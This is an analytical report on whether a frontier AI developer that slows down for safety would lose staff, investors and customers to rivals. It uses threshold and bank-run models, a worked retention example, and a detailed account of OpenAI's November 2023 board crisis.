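# Loss of staff, funding and customers at an AI developer that slows down

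## What the argument says and what an AI developer depends on

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each sells access to its current models while it trains stronger ones, and by 2026 some of their leaders had come to think the stronger ones were arriving too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the improvement of its models so that work on their risks can keep up.

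A company that agrees AI development should slow down could slow down on its own. The common objection is that this would be useless or worse, because its researchers, investors and customers would move to competitors who would carry on. The strength of that objection depends on what a frontier developer needs to keep going, and on where those things go if it loses them.

### The four inputs

A frontier developer runs on researchers, compute, investors' money and revenue from customers.

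An AI developer's researchers fall roughly into capabilities staff, who make models more able, and safety staff, who make them safer or test them, though many people do both. Few people have trained the largest models, and those who have change employers readily. Fortune (2026) described a stream of well-known researchers leaving Google DeepMind, with talent moving to OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers pay such people partly in shares, so their earnings depend on what investors think the company is worth.

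Compute is the computing power that trains models and runs them for customers. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a company has to divide it between research and customers. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each developer sets aside a fixed amount of compute for safety, chooses a share for capability research and serves customers with the rest. The baseline assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into research. Too little compute limits sales as well as research. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a shortage of capacity would mean that Anthropic "cannot sell the intelligence".

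Developers commit large sums to computing capacity years ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion after a close reading of its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

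Investors' money pays the costs that revenue does not yet cover. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts made public by a journalist. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) illustrates the need for investment with OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company and finally to a public benefit corporation, which removed the limits on its fundraising.

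Anthropic seems less dependent on investors in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to an accounting rule that required the company to revalue notes that convert into shares when its share price rose. Cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Dependence on investors therefore varies considerably between developers and from one year to the next.

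Anthropic's customers are mostly other businesses. Many of them pay by use for an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts above $1 million a year. Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) that total revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

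Each input helps to bring in the others. Money buys compute. Compute and researchers together produce a better model, which wins customers. Growing revenue leads investors to put in more money at a higher share price, which makes the researchers' shares worth more. Researchers also have a professional reason to go where the compute is, since large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share and access to the best talent and data among the rewards of being first.

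Sometimes the same organisation supplies both compute and funding. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors, and it received close to half of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

The worry is that slowing down can reverse this cycle. A weaker model brings in less revenue, the share price falls, researchers look for other jobs, and the next model is weaker still. Even a leading company may have little room to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

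### What counts as slowing down

A slowdown is any deliberate delay for safety, such as stopping training, holding back a finished model, or moving staff from capabilities to safety work. These measures strain different inputs, and people who argue about "pausing" often have different measures in mind. Amodei, for example, says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

A pause is a slowdown in which some or all training of new models stops for a time, while existing products usually stay on sale. It affects researchers and compute first. Capabilities staff lose the training runs they came to work on, and the company has to find another use for hardware it has already agreed to pay for. Customers may notice nothing for months. A pause can also be partial. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop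 only certain research and development activities. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggests that a paused company could go on building specialised systems, such as ones that predict protein structures, and better products based on its existing models. That would leave some capabilities staff with work to do. The same post recommends warning every new employee that the value of their shares "might tank" when the pause comes.

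Holding back a release reduces revenue first, and the losses could grow quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept improving would lose market position at 2.07 log points a year, or about a sixth of its market share in the first month. Its research need not slow, though. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which it described as too powerful to release publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. Its staff went on using Mythos internally, and in a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent guessed that it multiplied their output about fourfold compared with having no AI (Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower). A company can therefore withhold a model from the public and keep its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present level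 of ability.

Moving people to safety work is the least visible of the three from outside. Some capabilities staff may dislike the change in their work, but customers and investors notice only when the next AI model arrives late. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* analyses this choice with a model in which firms divide resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of disaster and delays arrival.

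### The argument in steps

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' report on the statement, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described a consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". That is a stronger claim than the signatories made, since a company can be under heavy pressure not to slow down and still be able to do so. There is also some reason to be suspicious when a company says it has no choice. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to technology companies' long record of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

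None of these statements spells out how the pressure would work. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. A slowdown makes a developer less attractive to researchers, investors and customers.
2. Enough of them leave, or withhold new money, to matter.
3. What the developer loses goes to rival frontier developers.
4. Those rivals are no more careful than the developer that slowed down.
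5. Therefore the overall risk from AI does not fall.

In a stronger version of the argument, the rivals are less careful than the developer that slows down, so its slowdown raises the risk. Anthropic makes this argument when it warns that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. For example, caution might attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's recruiting, and the practices need not include a halt in training. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its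 mission. A slowdown could well repel some people and attract others, in which case the net effect matters.

A developer can also become less attractive without losing staff, customers or funding. Unhappy employees may stay for their shares. A business that has built its software around one model has to spend time and money to switch. Investors who have bought new shares from a company cannot ordinarily ask for their money back, but they can sell the shares to someone else or refuse to contribute next time. Such a refusal is a serious threat to a company that needs cash this year, but a much weaker one to a company with $131 billion on hand.

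The effect of a slowdown on competitors also depends on where the losses go. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes the feared case, in which staff leave a paused company and speed up the work of others. The post also raises a possibility that the five steps leave out, which is that angry employees could stay and break the pause from inside. But people who leave don't always join an existing rival. David Silver, one of the best-known researchers to leave DeepMind, founded a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Others might move to universities or stop working, and investors might buy shares in something other than AI. The transfer share is the part of the lost staff, money or compute that ends up with rival frontier developers. If it is small, a slowdown can hurt the company badly and still do little for its competitors.

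A developer can easily deceive itself when it claims that its rivals are less careful. As Lawfare observes, each developer might believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right. An essay in Time compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons, "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". If a company of only average caution slows down and its researchers join a more careful one, the risk may fall.

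Even with all four premises granted, the conclusion also requires that rivals do not slow down in response. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that they would not, because going faster is plausibly the better choice whatever others do: if competitors hold back, the fast company may capture the market, and if they race, a slow company becomes obsolete. The first half of that reasoning is the weak point, because a company that would itself suffer in a catastrophe has a reason not to race when others hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed between zero and full racing. For intermediate levels of danger, the model has two stable outcomes, one where both firms race and one where both hold back. In either outcome, neither firm gains by changing course alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one developer cuts its research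 to the level that would suit them all jointly, its rivals slow too, but only part of the way.

### Which steps evidence can test

The most testable part of the argument is whether people and money leave, and where they go. Researchers' moves are often public, investors value the company at each funding round, and there are records of what businesses spend on different models. Whether a slowdown makes a company less attractive is harder to observe directly, but resignations, job offers and the reasons employees give provide some evidence. Rivals' carefulness can be compared using their published safety rules and disclosed incidents, though there is no agreed way to combine these into an overall measure. The conclusion about overall risk cannot be observed directly because it concerns disasters that have not happened, so assessing it requires models like those above.

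The number of people who leave an AI developer after it slows down is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would have left anyway. DeepMind, for example, was losing prominent researchers in the first half of 2026 while it was still trying to win the AI race.

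## How departures can feed on themselves

Employees' decisions to leave a company influence one another. A researcher at a developer that has just announced a pause might be willing to wait it out but resign because colleagues seem likely to leave. Part of the reason is money, since shares lose value when the people who build the models leave. Training a large model also takes a team, and a team that has lost its best engineers is a worse place to do research. Each departure therefore gives the remaining staff a slightly stronger reason to leave.

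*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) describes what happened at Credit Suisse in 2021, when two firms to which the bank was exposed collapsed. The collapses reduced the bank's profits and angered senior bankers who had nothing to do with either firm. These bankers began to leave, and others followed because "nobody wanted to be the last man standing". Hoffmann and Vladimirov call this a worker run, in which people leave because they expect others to, although they would have stayed if they had known that everyone else was staying.

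### Thresholds and bank runs

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. He adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on people leaving their neighbourhoods, and applied it to strikes, migration and walking out of boring lectures.

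His main example is a riot. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after seeing one rioter needs to see two instead, the instigator riots alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has acted so far, a share F(r) will have acted by the next round, so the process stops where F(r) = r. The spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. In one of Granovetter's calculations, thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 25 percent, and a tiny increase in the standard deviation, at around 12.2, raises the final number of rioters from about six to nearly 100. So a survey showing that the typical researcher is loyal would not rule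 out an exodus. Friendships matter too. If friends count double, someone with a threshold of 50 percent may join when only 48 percent have, because most of that person's friends are among them. A research group could empty this way while the company as a whole had barely shrunk.

Granovetter's rioters respond to what others have already done, while bank depositors also act on what they expect others to do. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that invests deposits in projects that pay well if they run to completion but return only the original investment if stopped early. The bank promises early withdrawers slightly more than they put in, and pays them in order of arrival until the money runs out.

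Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank and may withdraw $1.10 on demand. If only the few who need cash withdraw, the others do better by waiting. If all 100 try to withdraw at once, the bank can raise only $100, so it pays 90 people in full and has $1 left for the other ten. It therefore makes sense for depositors who don't need cash to do whatever they expect the others to do. Almost anything that changes those expectations, including a run at a different bank, can shift depositors from one outcome to the other.

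Announcing a pause could have the same effect on staff, but the analogy with a bank is imperfect. A researcher who resigns does not draw on a common pool. The outside offer comes from another company and may still be there next month, so waiting is safer for an employee than for a depositor. On the other hand, a bank can suspend withdrawals or the government can insure deposits, and Diamond and Dybvig show that either can remove the reason to run. Hoffmann and Vladimirov find no obvious equivalent for workers. The bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model is also sound until the run starts, whereas a long pause may itself make a company worth less, so leaving is not always a mistake.

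Law firms are a closer comparison. Morley's *Why Law Firms Collapse* reviewed 37 collapses of large firms and found that many were still profitable when they closed. Partners are paid from profits, so each departure tends to cut the pay of those who remain, and American professional rules stop firms from restricting partners' exit. Salaried staff, including junior lawyers, mostly stayed to the end. In the 16 collapsed firms for which Morley had data, partner departures accelerated before the collapse, with about 11 percent leaving in the last six months and almost 16 percent in the last twelve. Those figures are probably too low, because the database records a move only when the partner appears at a new firm. Departures did not accelerate in this way at healthy firms with similar profits.

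Morley also argues that the partners who leave first tend to do the most damage, since people who bring in more than they cost can usually get a better deal elsewhere. The same may well be true of AI researchers. They have a salary and a large shareholding, which puts them somewhere between a law firm's partners and its salaried staff.

### A worked example

A simple rule captures the decision. An employee stays if

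salary + equity × expected share staying + personal attachment ≥ outside offer

Equity here means the value of the shares an employee will receive by staying, calculated as if the whole staff stayed. Attachment is the monetary value that employee places on reasons to stay other than pay, such as good colleagues or belief in the company's purpose.

Take an invented company, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Salary is 0.5, equity is 2.0 and the outside offer is 2.2. Attachment varies evenly across the staff from 0 to 1. Call the expected share staying p. An employee stays if his or her attachment is at least

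2.2 − 0.5 − 2.0p = 1.7 − 2p

Since attachment runs evenly from 0 to 1, the share of staff with at least that much of it is

1 − (1.7 − 2p) = 2p − 0.7

(with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1). The tipping point is the expectation that exactly fulfils itself:

p = 2p − 0.7, so p = 0.7

The tipping point is when people expect 70 percent to stay. If they expect 75 percent, 80 percent will want to stay. Once they expect 80 percent, 90 percent will want to stay, and after that everyone, so departures die out. If they expect 65 percent, only 60 percent will want to stay, then 50, then 30, then nobody.

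Now suppose that a pause cuts equity from 2.0 to 1.8. The share who want to stay becomes 1.8p − 0.7, and the tipping point is

p = 1.8p − 0.7, so p = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

Before the pause, a cascade would begin only if staff expected more than three in ten of their colleagues to leave, but now slightly more than one in eight is enough. If everyone stayed, even an employee with no attachment would receive 2.3, which is better than the outside offer. A cascade would therefore leave all staff worse off, especially the most attached. But the margin is thin, and if equity fell below 1.7, the least attached would leave even if they expected everyone else to stay, and the rest would follow.

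A retention payment of 0.2 to everyone who stays changes the share to 1.8p − 0.5:

p = 1.8p − 0.5, so p = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The payment equals the fall in equity, but it lowers the tipping point to below its level before the pause. This is because the payment is worth 0.2 however many colleagues stay, while the lost equity was worth 0.2 only if everyone stayed.

The example makes the company look more fragile than most real ones, because its shares lose value in proportion to the staff it loses and it never replaces anyone. Hoffmann and Vladimirov also assume that a firm cannot find equally productive replacements in time. But they cite an annual quit rate of 23 percent over two decades, and most companies evidently cope with that. They also cite a study of more than ten million workers in which one resignation from a team was associated with a 9 percent higher probability of further resignations.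 That suggests contagion, though a bad manager could drive out several people without their influencing one another.

However, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examined 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany and found that, on average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay. Replacing people is expensive, so an employer that has lost one worker has reason to pay more to keep the others. An earlier version by Jäger and Heining found an exception that matters for AI companies: when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations. Unlike a resignation, a death also gives colleagues no information about the company's prospects. The study is therefore good evidence that losing a person need not lead others to leave, but weaker evidence about departures that people read as a warning.

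### Changing the assumptions

In the example, the pause affects only the value of shares. A real pause could also raise attachment if staff are proud of the decision. Raising everyone's attachment by 0.2 would have the same effect as the retention payment, and raising it by 0.14 would return the tipping point to 70 percent. Either increase would make a cascade less likely but still possible.

Pride is unlikely to be universal, though. Suppose the pause delights some people and dismays others, so that attachment still averages 0.5 but now runs from −0.5 to 1.5. A fifth of the staff would then leave even if they expected everyone else to stay, and the rest would follow in later rounds. A large enough group whose members will stay whatever happens does prevent a cascade. If 39 percent of the staff are certain to stay and the others' attachment runs from 0 to 1, the most attached of the others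 will stay too, then the next most attached, and so on until nobody wants to leave. Hoffmann and Vladimirov make a similar point with two workers, Alice and Bob. A firm that can afford only one safe salary gives it to Alice, and Bob can then accept pay that depends on the firm's success because he knows she will stay.

Rivals' capacity to hire matters just as much. If they have room for only 10 percent of the staff, and nobody else makes comparable offers, at least 90 percent will stay. That is above the tipping point of 87.5 percent, so a cascade cannot start. If they have room for 30 percent, fear of an exodus is reasonable again, but departures stop when the places run out. Limited places also give staff a reason to leave early, as in a bank run, because anyone who hesitates may find the jobs gone.

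A rival that promises to take everyone can make a mass exit more likely. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models the members of a board who can leave together to found a successor, which survives only if enough of them join. For some values of the costs and benefits, there are two stable outcomes. Either there is a mass exit, or only the people who would have gone anyway leave. If an outside host commits in advance to support the successor however few members join, leaving becomes the best choice for every member whose cost of moving is low enough, and only the mass exit remains stable. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023 said they had such a promise.

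Selling shares for cash does not prevent departures, even though it makes staff less dependent on their colleagues. They keep the cash whether they stay or leave, so it gives them no reason to stay. Suppose staff at the paused company have sold half their shares and staying will bring them only the other half, worth 0.9. The fraction who want to stay is then 0.9p − 0.7. Even if everyone expected full staffing, only 20 percent would stay, so most would leave without any cascade.

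The result depends on when the cash is paid. If the company instead replaced half the shares with 0.9 in cash, payable only to those who stay, the fraction of staff who stay would be 0.9p + 0.2. That is higher than p at every level, so everyone ends up staying. Vladimirov likewise argues in *Financing Skilled Labor* that pay in shares makes turnover more contagious, while deferred fixed pay improves retention. The same algebra applies if the shares kept half their value however many people left, for instance because customers went on paying for existing models. One of the most important unknowns is therefore how much of a developer's value would survive the loss of its researchers.

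Vesting, the schedule on which employees come to own promised shares, also provides some protection. *Shared Hardships Strengthen Bonds (2024)* notes that leaving costs people more when they are only partly vested in a company retirement plan than when they are fully vested, and unvested shares work the same way. When someone leaves and forfeits unvested shares, the remaining workers also end up with a larger share of the firm. In an example from Hoffmann and Vladimirov, a firm has 100 shares outstanding and promises each of two workers 50 more for staying. If both stay, each owns 25 percent of the firm. If one leaves, the other's stake rises to 33 percent, so the firm would have to lose more than a quarter of its value before the remaining worker was worse off. The effect is smaller where outside investors own most of the company.

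A pause that everyone knows will be short should hardly affect the value of shares. If equity fell only from 2.0 to 1.98, the tipping point would move from 70 to 71.4 percent. A short pause adds little to the danger, although departures could still feed on themselves at a company whose staff already expected many people to leave. The danger also depends on whether staff believe the end date. If the company extends the pause once, they may stop trusting the next date and value their shares less.

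### Lenders, investors and customers

Lenders can pull out for much the same reason as staff. Diamond and Dybvig extend their argument to a company that finances long projects with short-term loans. A lender who expects the others not to renew their loans may not renew either, even though the company could have repaid everyone if they had all renewed. Bankruptcy law offers some protection because it can hold creditors off while a viable company recovers, much as a bank can suspend withdrawals.

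New investors face a similar problem. Investing $1 billion in a company that needs $10 billion for its next model is a poor choice if the other $9 billion will not arrive. Each investor's decision depends on the share of investors they expect to take part, as each employee's decision in the example depended on the share of staff they expected to stay, so doubts about a funding round can be enough to make it fail.

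Ordinary shareholders cannot take back money they have already invested, so a run by investors threatens an AI developer mainly when it has to raise or renew funds. Law firm partners, by contrast, can withdraw their capital, as Morley points out. Howrey, one of the firms that collapsed, paid departed partners more than $113 million in capital in its last full year, when its revenue was $262 million.

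The two kinds of run can trigger each other. A failed funding round lowers the value of employees' shares, which raises the tipping point for staff. Departures can also alarm lenders. Loan agreements at the law firms in Morley's review often required a minimum number of partners or limited how many could leave within a set period, so enough resignations could put a firm in breach even while it was paying its debts on time.

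Customers depend on one another much less. A business that uses a model through an API gets the same answers whether or not other businesses use it. If a rival's model becomes better or cheaper, thousands of businesses may leave in the same month, but this is not a cascade, because they are reacting to the rival's model and not to each other. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Granovetter's model adds little when most people would act the same way whatever others did.

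One exception is a customer planning to build on one model for years, who has to care whether the developer will survive, and so whether other customers will keep paying. But when computing power is scarce, a departing customer also frees capacity for those who remain, which could improve their service.

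## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The best-known threat of a mass departure from a frontier developer came in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, almost all the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. This was close to a worker run, but it began with a leader's removal rather than a pause, so it is limited evidence about what happens when a developer slows down.

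### The five days

A nonprofit board with six seats controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, held two of the seats. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that these four signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

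The directors told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November that they were removing him as CEO, and published the news at once. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* quotes their statement, which gave only one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. They removed Brockman from the board the same day. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

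Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of compute, heard about the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

Investors and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Soon afterwards Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire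 Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues.

The staff letter followed on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced it. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that they would do so "imminently" unless every director stepped down and the board appointed new independent directors. They also wanted Altman and Brockman back.

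The number of signatures rose through the day. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 employees by the end of Monday. Field gives a final figure of more than 750. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that all the signatories worked at OpenAI. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had backed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed and apologised publicly.

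Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. OpenAI announced Altman's return with that board the same night.

### Why the threat was believable

The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. This offer removed the two main obstacles to a mass exit: a shortage of jobs at rivals and doubt about whether colleagues would leave too.

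Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That is an average of about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the real amounts would have varied enormously. The signatories probably didn't know the figure. Their letter mentioned positions but not pay.

Compute and technology mattered as much as salaries. A researcher who moves to a rival normally has to leave the old employer's models and code behind. But Microsoft already ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and it held rights to the technology. Nadella said in On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He was reassuring customers and had reason to make the transition sound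 easy, but few other companies could have made a similar claim.

Other employers also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Mustafa Suleyman invited staff to join his start-up, Inflection.

OpenAI's staff also stood to lose money. The company was conducting a tender offer, in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors at a set price. Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to Fortune, the offer was due to close in early December and the investors had not yet wired the money. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimated that key employees would each have shares worth more than $10 million. Thrive was still willing to go ahead, but on the assumption that Altman would return.

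Employees therefore faced three possible outcomes that Monday. If they stayed under Shear, the share sale might well collapse. If they moved to Microsoft, their finances would depend on how generously it replaced the shares they lost. If Altman returned, the sale could go ahead as planned. The third outcome was clearly the best for most employees, so they had a strong reason to threaten to leave but much less reason to follow through. Had the sale closed a month earlier, they would have had less to gain from forcing Altman's return, but also less reason to stay at a company in trouble.

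DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays Business Insider interviews in which a former employee called the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, reported that several employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and people who stayed at OpenAI had little reason to say afterwards that they had wanted to leave.

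Even so, the board could not safely treat the letter as a bluff, whether or not all 747 signatories meant to leave. If only the people most attached to Altman had left, the company could have lost enough staff to give the reluctant signatories their own reasons to follow, and Microsoft's offer would still have been open to them.

### What investors and Microsoft could do

OpenAI's investors had few formal powers. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that its venture capital investors had bought their shares through tender offers and held no board seats. Their agreements apparently contained no "key man" clause, which gives investors certain rights if a named person leaves the company. Some considered suing, but Paul Weitzel, a law professor quoted in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy), thought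 they would have a "weak case", since the law leaves companies free to make business decisions that turn out badly. Another law professor, Minor Myers, said that employees had more leverage over the board than investors did.

Investors could withhold money by declining to complete the tender offer. Some also considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more. Investors could also help employees to organise. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the staff letter. If so, the letter was not purely a spontaneous act by employees, and investors and staff were not fully independent sources of pressure.

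Microsoft had more formal power than the others, though not over the choice of chief executive. A 2019 OpenAI memo gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. It had no board seat, and in practice its influence came from the jobs it had offered and the compute it supplied. During the negotiations on Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about possible new directors, and both rejected some of them. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI's board could have ignored him.

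The directors kept their legal authority throughout the crisis, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. OpenAI's structure shielded the board from shareholders so that it could put the mission before profit, but the structure could not stop employees from resigning or another company from hiring them.

### What the participants said later

Much of the internal detail came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and the jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. The testimony is useful, but the witnesses were describing events in which their own conduct was at issue, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

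Toner said that no single act had led to Altman's dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. The board's doubts grew after conversations with Sutskever and Murati, and Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and thought that dismissal was appropriate. Many of his examples came from Murati, and he had not checked them with the other people involved.

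Safety was part of the background to the crisis. In a text message at the time, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", meaning control of artificial general intelligence. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) lists safety protocols among the directors' concerns, alongside lying and a lack of candour. But Murati testified that her own complaints were "completely management related". According to Gulf News, Shear denied press reports that the board had acted because Altman was underestimating the dangers of AI.

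Sutskever also testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He had seriously misjudged them, and the board's silence made matters worse. By Altman's account, the directors would not tell him what he had been less than candid about, and Nadella said he could not get a clear answer either. Toner partly blamed Murati, who could have told her colleagues that her own concerns had contributed to the decision, but did not. In testimony that Field reported, Toner said Murati had waited to see who would win without realising that her support could decide the outcome. Murati said the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

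Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives told directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her reply became the most quoted remark of the crisis, and the employees cited it in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that November 2023 was not such a case.

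The remark is easy to defend in principle, since OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a company can become an obstacle to its own purpose. But destroying OpenAI would have done little to slow AI development if nearly all its researchers had continued the same work at Microsoft. The directors seem to have recognized this. Murati had told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits", but Toner testified, as Luciano-Adams reported, that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" on how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She also said that the offer made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

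On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this, denying that she had brought about the call and saying that the other directors had not supported a merger. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported her testimony that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". They also reported that the board had discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Sutskever's and Toner's accounts conflict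 less than they seem to, since a director can want to consider a merger without favouring it.

A merger would have put OpenAI's models under the control of a company that presented itself as more careful. The staff probably would not have moved with the models, because from Sunday night they had an offer to work under Altman at Microsoft. Microsoft may also have been able to block the merger if its 2019 approval rights still applied.

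### The crisis as evidence about slowdowns

The employees were reacting to the sudden removal of their chief executive, for reasons that nobody would explain to them. OpenAI's board never announced a pause or published a finding that a model was dangerous. Some employees may have suspected that a slowdown would follow. Shear had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI, and the South China Morning Post reported that this helped win over the directors. It also reported that Altman had clashed with board members over how quickly to develop AI. But the letter complained about the directors' competence and conduct, so it is impossible to tell how many people would have signed a similar letter about a pause.

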